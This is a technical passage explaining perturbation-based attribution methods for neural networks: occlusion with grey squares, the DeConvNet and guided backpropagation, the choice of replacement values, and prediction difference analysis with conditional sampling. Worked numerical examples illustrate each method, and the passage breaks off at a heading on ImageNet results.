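# Perturbation-based attribution for neural networks: occlusion, conditional sampling and randomisation tests

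## Explaining a prediction by changing the input

Perturbation-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a trained machine-learning model. The user changes one part of an input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Repeating this for each part gives every part an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributed to the output for that input. The best-known early example is in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), where Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how an image classifier's output changed. Researchers have since applied similar methods to tables, text and DNA sequences.

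Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog", and its developer wants to know which part of the picture produced the label, because a model can reach the right label for a bad reason. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, deliberately created such a case by training networks to tell cats from dogs on 4,800 photographs of each, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. On new photographs watermarked in the same proportions, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.92. The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. It fell to 0.79 when half of each class had the watermark. The networks had come to depend on the watermark, which the first test did not show. A good attribution method should reveal this dependence from individual photographs.

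### Models, features and logits

We write f for the trained model, x for one input and f(x) for the output. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the input changes. A feature is any part of the input that the user changes as a unit, such as a pixel, a patch of pixels, a word or a table column.

Much of the early work concerns convolutional networks, a type of neural network for images. Zeiler and Fergus trained one that takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Its first layer slides 96 small filters over the image. Each filter is a block of learned weights, and at each position the network computes a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter. This produces one map per filter, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The network then sets negative values to zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU) and keeps only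 the largest value in each small neighbourhood (pooling), which shrinks the maps. Four more layers process the maps similarly, with later filters responding to larger and more complex patterns. Finally, fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every value from the layer below, reduce the maps to one number per class.

That number is the class's logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because of the division, a class's probability also depends on every other class's logit. For example, if a model with two classes gives an image a dog logit of 4 and a cat logit of 2, the probability of "dog" is 0.88. If covering a cushion in the image lowers the cat logit to 0 but leaves the dog logit at 4, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.98.

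Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ran into this in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they searched for artificial images that a network would assign most strongly to a class. They maximised the class's logit because a search can raise its probability just by lowering the other classes' logits. Probabilities are still reasonable to explain. If the developer wants to know why the model chose "dog" over "cat", the cushion is part of the answer. But the two scales can rank the same patches differently, so users need to know which scale a score is on to interpret it.

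### The removal formula and its three choices

Let S be the set of features under examination. Its score is

score(S) = f(x) − f(x with S replaced)

where f stands for a single number, such as the dog logit. If that logit is 4 and falls to 1 when someone covers the animal's head, the head scores 3. A negative score means that the features counted against the class. When S holds just one feature, the result is the leave-one-out score. Some methods replace S with random values, and then the second term is an average over many draws from a replacement distribution.

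Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, traced 26 published methods to this operation. Researchers had developed the methods in fields as far apart as computer vision and game theory, and the methods often differed only in details that could be transferred from one to another. The formula leaves three choices open, and a user has to make all three before computing a number.

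The user has to choose which features to change together. Changing a single pixel seldom matters much, since its neighbours carry nearly the same information. Changing a whole patch has a larger effect but gives a coarser map. The grouping also determines how many times the model must run. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changing each pixel in turn takes 50,176 runs, while changing patches of 16 by 16 pixels takes only 196. Trying every combination of those 196 patches would take about 10⁵⁹ runs, so methods that consider combinations have to sample them or take some other shortcut.

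Removing features also means choosing what to put in their place, because a convolutional network accepts only a complete grid of numbers and a black or grey patch is still input. Covert and colleagues list several options, including zeros, blurring, the output of a generative model, and values drawn from other examples in the data. Some of these remove less information than they appear to. Covert and colleagues point out that a mountain is still recognisable after blurring. Other replacements can add edges, to which convolutional networks respond strongly. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) warn in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a block of uniform colour can affect the output unpredictably for this reason.

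The choice of replacement value can completely change an input's attribution score, even in a simple model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1) to show how attributions depend on a reference point. Replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x₁ gets a score of 1. Replacing it with 1, which might be its typical value, leaves the output at 1, so the score is 0. Both scores are correct, but they are measured against different alternatives to the same input.

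The last choice is how to summarise the change. The user has to pick a quantity to measure, which may be a logit, a probability or the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction), and decide what to do with the results from different sets of features. Reporting each leave-one-out score as it stands takes the least computation, with one extra run per feature when the replacement is a fixed value. Shapley values average a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features. Other methods search for a small set whose removal destroys the prediction, and report the set without scoring its members. Covert and colleagues cover the same decisions but count the quantity to measure as a separate choice. They also found that the choices combine freely, and built more than 60 new methods by mixing them.

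### What the scores describe

The formula so far explains one prediction, but researchers also use removal to rank features over a whole dataset. The standard method is the permutation test, which shuffles one column of a table, so that each row receives another row's value, and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. In *Removal-based explanations*, a 2022 lecture, Covert and Lee compare this test with occlusion, which replaces a feature with a fixed value. Both corrupt one feature at a time, but the permutation test measures the effect on performance over the dataset, which requires the true labels, while occlusion measures the effect on a single output and requires no label.

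The rankings and the individual scores can disagree. A feature that decides the outcome for only three patients in ten thousand will rank low, even though it fully explains the outcome for those three. Averaging the individual scores does not always resolve the disagreement. If a feature raises the output on half the examples and lowers it by the same amount on the rest, its signed scores average to zero even though it changed every prediction. Some dataset-level scores are exact averages of individual scores, but in Covert and colleagues' example, the individual scores measure changes in the loss, not in the output.

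Whether a score says anything about the world outside the model is a separate matter. In the watermark experiment the watermark influences the networks, and within that collection of photographs it also goes along with dogs. It has no effect on which animal stood in front of the camera. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate these cases by stating what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant in each sense:

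- For the model, the output never depends on the feature, whatever the other features are.
- For statistical association, the feature carries no information about the true outcome, either by itself or once the other features are known.
- For prediction, the best model without the feature does as well as the best model with it.
- For causation, intervening on the feature leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged.

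A feature can be irrelevant in one of these senses and relevant in another. If a table has two nearly identical columns, a model may use one and ignore the other. The ignored column then scores zero, although it may be highly informative about the outcome. Conclusions about the world therefore need assumptions beyond the score, and Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, accept such conclusions only "under certain conditions". Sarpong and Commey regard the confusion of attribution with causal effect as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses. For example, a doctor who learns that a blood value drove a model's diagnosis has learned about the model, and needs other evidence to judge whether treating that blood value would help the patient.

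### Perturbations and gradients

The main alternative to perturbation is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a feature moves by an infinitesimal amount. Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivative of a class's logit with respect to every colour value in the image, took the absolute value, kept the largest of the three values at each pixel and displayed the result as a saliency map. This takes a single backward pass through the network. Perturbation needs a new forward pass for every change, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) count among its main drawbacks in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

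Perturbation requires much less access to the model than a backward pass, which needs the model's weights and works only if the model is differentiable. Perturbation requires only submitting inputs and reading outputs, so it also works on ensembles of decision trees or on a model that a company offers only through an online interface. Grün and colleagues based their classification partly on this difference. In it, methods that modify the input treat the network as a black box.

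Gradients and perturbations also measure different things. Let f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, because a tiny change in x doesn't change the output. But replacing x with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the removal score is 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same function, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to argue that raw gradients fail a basic requirement: if two inputs differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature should not get a score of zero.

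In the terms of Raskutti and colleagues, x is irrelevant at this point and in a neighbourhood around it, but not globally. An input that is irrelevant everywhere has a zero gradient, but a zero gradient at one point doesn't show that the input is irrelevant everywhere. A removal score of zero doesn't show this either, because the score depends on the replacement value. Here it is zero if 3 is replaced by 2 instead of 0, and 0.125 if the replacement is drawn uniformly between 0 and 4. The removal score can also be zero where the gradient is not. For example, f(x) = x(1 − x) has a slope of −1 at x = 1, but replacing 1 by 0 doesn't change the output.

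Gradient methods can handle the flat stretch if they use a reference point. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and multiplies the average by the distance between them. For min(x, 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the gradient is 1 over the first third of the line and zero afterwards. The average is 1/3 and the distance is 3, so the attribution is 1, the same as the removal score. The method needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations, and the user again has to choose what to compare the input with.

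Clark and colleagues tested whether five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, could reveal that a network used a watermark as a sign of "dog". All five work with gradients or pass scores backwards through the network. The networks had been trained on pictures with watermarks spread unevenly across the classes, spread evenly or absent, and the researchers measured how much of the importance fell on the watermarked area. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in that measure, while what the network had learned about watermarks explained at most 3%. A developer who saw the watermark highlighted therefore could not have concluded that the network used it to recognise dogs. Some of that importance may be genuine, because the networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test pictures carried one (an AUROC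 of 0.87 instead of 0.90). None of the five methods covers a region and reruns the model, so the experiment doesn't show how well occlusion would have done.

Replacing features one at a time can also fail where the output is flat. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output is min(x₁ + x₂, 1). When both inputs are 1, the gradient with respect to each is zero. Setting either input to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other keeps the sum at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are also zero. The output falls from 1 to 0 only when both inputs are set to 0.

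## Covering part of an image: occlusion and the DeConvNet

Zeiler and Fergus covered patches of a photograph to test whether their image classifier located the object or only used its surroundings, such as the water around a boat, to predict the label. They had trained the classifier on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

### Sliding a grey square

The procedure explains one photograph at a time:

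1. Run the network on the intact photograph. In layer 5, the last convolutional layer, find the feature map (the output of one filter) with the strongest response.
2. Cover the top left corner with a grey square and run the network again.
3. Record the probability of the correct class, the label with the highest probability and the total activity in the chosen feature map.
4. Move the square by a fixed step, called the stride, and repeat until it has passed over the whole photograph.

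The records form three maps, each with one cell per position of the square. A low value in the probability map means that covering that part of the photograph weakened the prediction. Subtracting the value from the probability for the intact photograph gives the attribution score of the covered patch.

Zeiler and Fergus do not state the size of their square or its stride, so this example uses a square 32 pixels wide and a stride of 8. On an image 224 pixels wide and high, the square's left edge can sit at pixel 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 192, giving (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions across, and there are also 25 down. The network therefore runs 25 × 25 = 625 times, plus once for the intact image. A stride of 1 would take 37,249 runs with the square in place, and a stride of 32 would take 49. All three records come from the same runs, so tracking the label and the feature map adds almost no computation.

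The number of runs grows quickly with the size of the image. At 8,192 pixels a side, the same square and stride would need more than a million. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which compares explanation methods on very large images, avoids this by setting both the patch width and the stride to one seventh of the image's side. This always gives 49 patches, but at 8,192 pixels a side each patch is about 1,170 pixels wide, so a small object shares its score with everything else in the patch.

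Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that each occlusion score is an actual change in the output, while the results of gradient-based methods are hard to relate to any particular change. This advantage partly makes up for the extra runs. In their experiments, setting single features to zero was also the best way to identify the few most important ones.

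### The DeConvNet

Zeiler and Fergus introduced a second technique in the same paper, the DeConvNet (short for deconvolutional network). It produces a picture of what activated a chosen unit inside the network. It does not perturb the input at all. The user runs the image through the network once, picks one activation, sets every other activation in that layer to zero and sends the result backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each layer on the way back applies three operations:

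- **Unpooling.** Max-pooling discards the location of the largest value in each neighbourhood. The DeConvNet therefore records the location during the forward pass, in what Zeiler and Fergus call a switch. If a neighbourhood held the values 1, 5, 0 and 2, a signal that later comes back to it goes to the place where the 5 was, and the other three places get zero.
- **Rectification.** The DeConvNet sets negative values to zero. The feature maps it is trying to reconstruct have passed through a ReLU, so they contain no negative values.
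- **Filtering.** The DeConvNet applies the network's own filters in transposed form, which in practice means flipping each one vertically and horizontally. Each value spreads back over the positions that the filter covered on the way forward, in proportion to the filter's weights.

The resulting picture, called a projection, looks like a fragment of the original photograph. For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus made projections from the nine validation images that activated it most. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, and layer 4 to more specific things such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. In layer 5, the projections for one map showed grass in the backgrounds of nine image patches that seemed to have little else in common.

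The projections also helped Zeiler and Fergus redesign an earlier network by Krizhevsky and colleagues. They saw artefacts in the layer 2 projections and traced them to the large stride of the first layer's filters, so they reduced the stride from 4 to 2 and the filter width from 11 pixels to 7. The revised network, which also had denser connections in its middle layers, left the correct class out of its top five guesses on 16.5% of validation images, compared with 18.1% for their copy of the original.

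### One feature map and the whole classifier

Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion to check the projections. If a projection shows a dog's face, covering the face should reduce the feature map's activity. In the three test photographs they present, activity fell strongly when the square covered the structure shown in the projection, and they took this as validating their other projections too. That seems too generous, because the check confirms only the structure's location, and a projection with the wrong details could still pass.

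The same photographs show that a single feature map and the classifier can depend on different things, although in the first, which contains a Pomeranian and a ball, both depend on the dog's face. The strongest layer-5 map responds to the face, and covering the face also sharply lowers the probability of "pomeranian". The top label stays "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but becomes "tennis ball" when the square hides the face and leaves the ball visible.

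In the second photograph, of a car, the strongest map responds to text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class depends most on the wheel. In the third, which contains several objects, the strongest map responds to faces, while the classifier is sensitive to the dog.

Zeiler and Fergus explain the third case by the classifier's use of many feature maps. Layer 5 has 256 of them, and the later layers use them all, so a map can respond strongly to text and still have little influence on the score for "car". A developer who looked only at the strongest map's projection, without measuring that score, would wrongly conclude that the network recognised the car by its text.

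Zeiler and Fergus concluded from these examples that the network locates objects, since the probability of the correct class drops significantly when the square covers the object. Three examples are weak evidence for a general claim. The experiment is also better at detecting dependence on an object than on its surroundings, because a square can cover a dog's face completely but leaves most of the lawn visible wherever it is placed.

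### The DeConvNet and the gradient

Simonyan and colleagues compared the DeConvNet with an ordinary gradient calculation layer by layer. In a convolutional layer, both pass the signal back through the flipped filter. In a max-pooling layer, both send it to the location of the maximum, which the DeConvNet records in a switch. They differ only at the ReLU. Let X be the value that entered the ReLU on the forward pass and R the signal that comes back to it. The gradient calculation keeps R where X is positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. The DeConvNet keeps R where R itself is positive, regardless of X.

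Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules in a method called guided backpropagation, which keeps R only where both X and R are positive. The following values illustrate the three rules:

| Forward value X | Returning signal R | Gradient | DeConvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
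| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row the DeConvNet drops a negative signal and so loses evidence against the chosen activation, as *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out. In the third row it passes a signal through a unit that was switched off for this image. The result is therefore not a true gradient and doesn't measure the effect of a small change to a pixel.

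Springenberg and colleagues also found that the DeConvNet depends heavily on max-pooling. They had trained a network without pooling layers, where some convolutional layers used a stride of 2 to shrink the maps, so there were no switches to record. The DeConvNet still gave clear patterns for the first few layers but failed to produce recognisable structure for higher ones. Their explanation is that a unit in a higher layer responds to many different patterns, so no single picture represents it, and a sharp reconstruction needs information from a particular image, which the switches normally supply. Guided backpropagation worked well without switches because the record of which units were active in the forward pass also carries information about the image.

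In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much of a projection comes from the chosen unit and how much from the image. They kept the switches from one photograph and projected the most active unit, a random unit and a random mixture of all the units in the layer. The resulting pictures barely differed, especially for deep layers.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain this mathematically in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analysed networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In these networks, the DeConvNet produces noise unless there is max-pooling. With max-pooling, the switches tend to mark the places where a filter matched the image, so each patch of the output is roughly a sum of the filters that matched the same patch of the image. With enough filters, the sum resembles the image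 patch itself. The DeConvNet is then partly reconstructing its input, whichever class the user asks about. They also found that, for a trained network given a photograph of a tabby cat, the DeConvNet's output hardly changed when they started from a different class's logit.

The projections by Zeiler and Fergus still contain information about the units, but much of it may come from how they chose the photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that an image which strongly activates a unit is representative of that unit even before anyone applies the DeConvNet. If all nine of a map's top images have grass in the background, a researcher can learn something about the map without a projection.

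Occlusion can also locate the part of an image that drives a unit, without the switches that the DeConvNet needs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used it to measure how much of an image each unit responds to. They took the images that activated a unit most and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different 11 by 11 pixel patch in each copy, at a stride of 3. They recorded the change in the unit's activation for each copy, then aligned the resulting maps on the unit's location and averaged them. In the last pooling layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, a unit can receive input from a square 195 pixels wide, but the region that affected the units was on average only 72 pixels wide. In the first pooling layer the two widths were close, at 19 and 17.8 pixels.

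### Do eyes correspond across dogs?

Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to study the network's internal activations. They tested whether the network treats one dog's left eye as the counterpart of another's, although nothing in its design defines such parts. They took five random photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the right eye in each, then the left eye, then the nose, and for comparison random parts of the dog.

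They computed the difference εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ for each image i, where xᵢ and x̃ᵢ are a layer's activations for the intact and covered photographs. They kept only the sign of each entry, which shows whether covering the part lowered or raised that activation. They then counted the entries whose signs differed between each pair of dogs. A score of zero would mean that covering the part moved every activation in the same direction in all five dogs.

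| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, covering an eye had a more consistent effect than covering a random part, which Zeiler and Fergus read as evidence of "some degree of correspondence". At layer 7 the difference almost disappears. They suggest this may be because the upper layers distinguish between dog breeds.

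Five photographs give only ten pairs, which aren't independent because each photograph appears in four of them. The ranges for the nose and the random parts overlap even at layer 5. The experiment also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the dogs' eyes were in similar places in all five photographs. Layer 5 activations still depend on position in the frame, so covering the eyes would then affect similar activations even in a network that had learned nothing about eyes. Covering the same place in every photograph, whatever was there, would have helped to test this.

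### Patch size and stride

Patch size can determine what an occlusion map shows. Ancona and colleagues covered one photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and only the larger squares produced a map focused on the main subject. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, showed the problem more clearly with a tennis ball on a black background 224 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all gave blank maps, because the network still recognised the ball from what remained. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted region grew with the patch and became larger than the ball.

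Some of that growth comes from geometry. At a stride of 1, a patch of width p touches an object of width s at s + p − 1 positions along each axis. A 53-pixel patch touches a 19-pixel ball at 71 positions, so the highlighted region could be almost four times as wide as the ball. The right patch size depends on the size of the object, which users don't know if they don't know what the network is responding to.

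Bansal and colleagues then compared maps for 1,735 ImageNet photographs. Changing the patch size from 29 pixels to 5, 17, 41 or 53 altered the occlusion maps more than changing the settings they tested in two other methods altered those methods' maps. When they changed the patch size by only one pixel, from 53 to 52 or 54, the maps looked nearly identical, but the score for how well they located the main object varied by about 10% of its average.

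Researchers often choose the mask size by eye or by a rough compromise. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a gradient-based method, compares occlusion masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chooses 35 as a balance between sharpness and smoothness. The same trade-off exists outside images. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applies occlusion to recordings of brain activity, with windows of 50 time points. According to the paper, a window that is too large hides local patterns, and one that is too small may not disturb a pattern spread over time. A sensible precaution is to try several sizes and distrust any feature that appears at only one.

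The stride controls how finely the map samples the image. If it equals the patch width, the patches form a grid without overlap, and an object that falls across four of them may never be fully covered. The brain-activity study moved its window by 25 points, so that neighbouring windows overlapped by half and the scores changed less abruptly. With a 32-pixel square and a stride of 8, a pixel near the middle of the image lies under 16 squares. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) gives each pixel the average score of all the patches that contain it.

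Averaging produces a smooth map at the resolution of single pixels, but it doesn't measure what each pixel contributed. *Growing a Neural Network* used patches of 5 by 5 pixels, so one influential pixel can raise the scores of neighbours up to four pixels away in each direction. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that even when patches don't overlap, the score a pixel gets from its patch can include joint effects of other pixels that don't involve it.

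### Probability or logit

Zeiler and Fergus recorded probabilities, which are easy to read but compress differences when the network is confident. Suppose a two-class classifier gives "pomeranian" a logit of 10 and "tennis ball" a logit of 2. If covering an ear lowers the first logit to 7, the probability of "pomeranian" falls by only 0.006. If the first logit had started at 3, the same drop of 3 would have lowered the probability by 0.61. An occlusion map of probabilities can therefore look almost blank for a confident prediction even when some patches contribute a lot to the logit.

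A class's probability can also rise because the covered patch held evidence for a competing class. Covering the cushion, for example, raised the probability of "dog" by lowering the logit for "cat". *Grad-CAM* similarly interprets patches that raise a class's score when covered as possible signs of other, confusing classes. Recording both classes' logits along with the probability shows which logit changed and requires no extra runs.

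### Grey squares and random pixels

The colour of the square also affects the scores. Many networks, including Zeiler and Fergus's, subtract an average from their input, so an input of zero represents an average pixel. Ancona and colleagues call zero the standard replacement value. They note that an all-zero input often produces outputs near zero, which makes the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary".

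They also point out that the network cannot distinguish a missing feature from a real one that happens to have the replacement value. For example, a black patch barely changes the fur of a black cat, so the fur can score close to zero even if the network depends on it. A user can detect this by repeating the test with a different colour. When Grün and colleagues built a software library for such methods, they found that the colour of the box changed the apparent importance of the features under it, and they let users choose the colour.

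The library also offers random pixel values, which Zhou and colleagues had used for their patches. The edges of a plain square can resemble something the network has learned to detect, and a patch of random pixels is less likely to do so. However, each run uses different random values and gives a slightly different map unless the user fixes the random seed or averages several runs.

A random fill can also be less random than its description suggests. *Growing a Neural Network* adds a little noise to each patch and then clips the pixel values to between 0 and 1. Since 0 is the average colour on its scale, the clipping turns every darker-than-average pixel into an average one, which changes the patch more than the noise does. The paper therefore calls the result a partial occlusion.

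A grey square or a patch of noise doesn't look like anything that would normally appear there in a photograph, so the score partly reflects the network's reaction to the strange patch. Prediction difference analysis, published in 2017, instead fills the covered area with values that are plausible given the surrounding pixels.

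## Replacing pixels with plausible samples: prediction difference analysis

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced prediction difference analysis in *Explaining classifications for individual instances* (2008) as a method for any classifier that outputs probabilities. A feature's score compares the probability the classifier assigns to a class given the feature's value with the probability it assigns without that value. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues adapted the method to images and deep networks in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017).

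### Three ways to treat a feature as unknown

The difficulty lies in finding out what the classifier would predict without the feature. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed three ways:

- Mark the feature as unknown. Few classifiers allow this. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, give the example of naive Bayes, which multiplies one factor per feature and can leave a factor out.
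- Retrain the classifier without the feature. For images this would take a new network for every pixel or patch, and each new network might rely on different evidence from the one that the user wants to explain.
- Keep the classifier and average its predictions over the values that the feature could have had.

The average is the only practical choice for a deep network. Writing x₋ᵢ for all the features except feature i, it is

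p(c | x₋ᵢ) = Σᵥ p(xᵢ = v | x₋ᵢ) · p(c | x₋ᵢ, xᵢ = v)

The sum runs over every possible value v. The first factor is the probability of v given the rest of the input, so more likely values get more weight. The second factor is the classifier's probability for class c when v replaces the real value. Conditional sampling draws replacement values according to the first factor.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) gives a reason to prefer this average. If the classifier outputs the true probability of each class given all the features, the average is the true probability given the remaining features, which is what an ideal classifier trained without feature i would output. If the classifier is not ideal, the average is still the function of the remaining features that comes closest, on average, to the classifier's output.

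With many features, however, the first factor, p(xᵢ = v | x₋ᵢ), is unknown. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko therefore assumed that the feature is independent of the others and replaced this factor with p(xᵢ = v), the frequency of the value in the data. In a table, this marginal sampling means copying the value from a randomly chosen row, which can give a two-year-old a height of 190 cm.

### Weight of evidence

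Zintgraf and colleagues compare the two probabilities with a measure that they took from the 2008 paper, the weight of evidence. The odds of a class are p/(1 − p), and the score of feature i is

WEᵢ = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x₋ᵢ)

The score is measured in bits, and a score of one bit means that removing the feature halves the odds. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5, a factor of 6, so the score is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.96, the odds fall from 99 to 24 and the score is still 2.04 bits, although the change in probability is only a tenth as large. Gu and Tresp describe another measure, the difference in log₂ p, which gives 0.58 bits in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

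The weight of evidence thus avoids the compression that makes occlusion maps of confident predictions look blank. With two classes, the log-odds in bits are the difference between the two logits divided by ln 2. Covering the Pomeranian's ear lowered the logit by 3, so it scores 4.33 bits whatever the logit's starting value.

A probability of exactly 0 or 1 would make the log-odds infinite, so both papers first apply the Laplace correction, which replaces p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. For a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a probability of 1 becomes 0.9992. The correction has little effect on mid-range probabilities but a large one near certainty. When the probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, the correction reduces the score from 3.32 bits to 1.03.

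### Conditional sampling from nearby pixels

Marginal sampling works badly for images because neighbouring pixels are closely related. In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier version of their paper, Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling give the example of a red pixel in a clear blue sky. Red pixels are common enough in photographs as a whole that marginal sampling will sometimes put one there.

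Zintgraf and colleagues could not feasibly model a pixel given all the rest of the image. Because a pixel depends mostly on nearby pixels, and in much the same way everywhere in the image, they conditioned only on a slightly larger patch around the pixels they wanted to remove. Covert and colleagues describe this as an approximation to sampling from the full conditional distribution. It still requires a model of how pixel values vary together, a drawback that Sarpong and Commey weigh against the benefit of more realistic replacements.

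Zintgraf and colleagues used a multivariate Gaussian, which describes the data by an average for each value and a covariance for each pair of values. The 2016 version estimates these from about 25,000 patches of ImageNet photographs. With the standard settings, the window to be removed is 10 pixels wide and sits inside a patch 14 pixels wide. With three colours per pixel, that makes 300 values inside the window (call them a) and 288 in the border around it (call them b). Given the border, the Gaussian for the window has

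mean = m(a) + C(a,b) C(b,b)⁻¹ (b − m(b))

covariance = C(a,a) − C(a,b) C(b,b)⁻¹ C(b,a)

where m is the average and C the covariance over the 25,000 patches. A case with one pixel and one neighbour is easier to follow. Let both have an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, with a correlation of 0.9. If the neighbour's brightness is 0.8, the replacement has a mean of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(1 − 0.81) = 0.09. Marginal sampling would ignore the neighbour and use 0.5 and 0.2.

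The covariance does not depend on the values of b, so the replacements vary as much in a smooth sky as in dense foliage, even though a real patch of sky is far easier to predict.

### Used by the model and hard to predict

The choice of replacement distribution can change a score greatly even when the model is trivial. Take two binary features that are each 1 half the time and agree 90% of the time. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores the second feature completely. These are the leave-one-out scores of feature 1, as plain differences in the output:

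| Replacement for feature 1 | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal sampling | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.1 | 0.9 |

At the input (1, 1), replacing feature 1 with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Marginal sampling draws a 1 half the time, so the average output is 0.5. Given that feature 2 is 1, conditional sampling draws a 1 in 90% of cases, so the average output falls only to 0.9. At (1, 0) the features disagree, which is rare, and conditional sampling draws a 1 only 10% of the time. Feature 2 scores 0 in every case because changing it never changes the output.

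A feature gets a high score under conditional sampling only if the model uses it and it is hard to predict from the rest of the input. Zintgraf and colleagues want this behaviour because they regard predictable pixels as redundant, but it means a low score doesn't show that the model ignored the feature. If the two features always agreed, feature 1 would score 0 even though it is the only feature the model uses. Researchers dispute whether this is a fault, and the answer depends on whether the user wants to describe the model or the data.

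### The algorithm

Zintgraf and colleagues expected a network to be robust to the loss of a single pixel, so they removed whole windows of adjacent pixels. The windows overlap, moving by one pixel at a time. For an image of n by n pixels, a window of width k inside a patch of width l, and S samples, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the intact image to get p(c | x). Create two grids of n by n zeros, one for the scores and one for counts.
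2. Take the first window and find a patch of width l that contains it, with the window as near the centre as the edge of the image allows.
3. Copy the image. Draw values for the window from the Gaussian, given the rest of the patch, and put them in the copy.
4. Run the classifier on the copy and add the probability of class c to a running total.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are S samples, then divide the total by S. The result estimates the probability of the class without the window.
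6. Compute the weight of evidence from this average and the original probability. Add it to the score of every pixel in the window, and add 1 to each of their counts.
7. Move to the next window and repeat from step 2. After the last window, divide each pixel's score by its count.

With a 10×10 window, a pixel in the middle of the image lies under 100 windows and its score is the average of theirs, while a corner pixel lies under only one. As with averaged occlusion maps, the result is smooth but doesn't isolate each pixel's contribution. According to *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024), the method measures a window's full joint effect, including any effects its pixels have in combination with pixels outside it.

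The same calculation can measure how a unit in one layer affects a unit z in a later layer. The user averages the activation of z over possible values of the earlier unit and subtracts this average from the actual activation. Zintgraf and colleagues call the result the activation difference. It replaces the weight of evidence because activations are not probabilities and so have no odds.

Zintgraf et al. used prediction difference analysis to find which pixels affect a hidden unit, as Zeiler and Fergus had done with a grey square. For each feature map, they scored every pixel's effect on each unit and averaged the scores across units. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, one feature map responded mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background. Unlike a DeConvNet projection, the averaged maps show actual changes in activation. However, averaging can hide a pixel's influence, because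 a pixel that raises some units' activations and lowers others' may score near zero.

### Results on ImageNet

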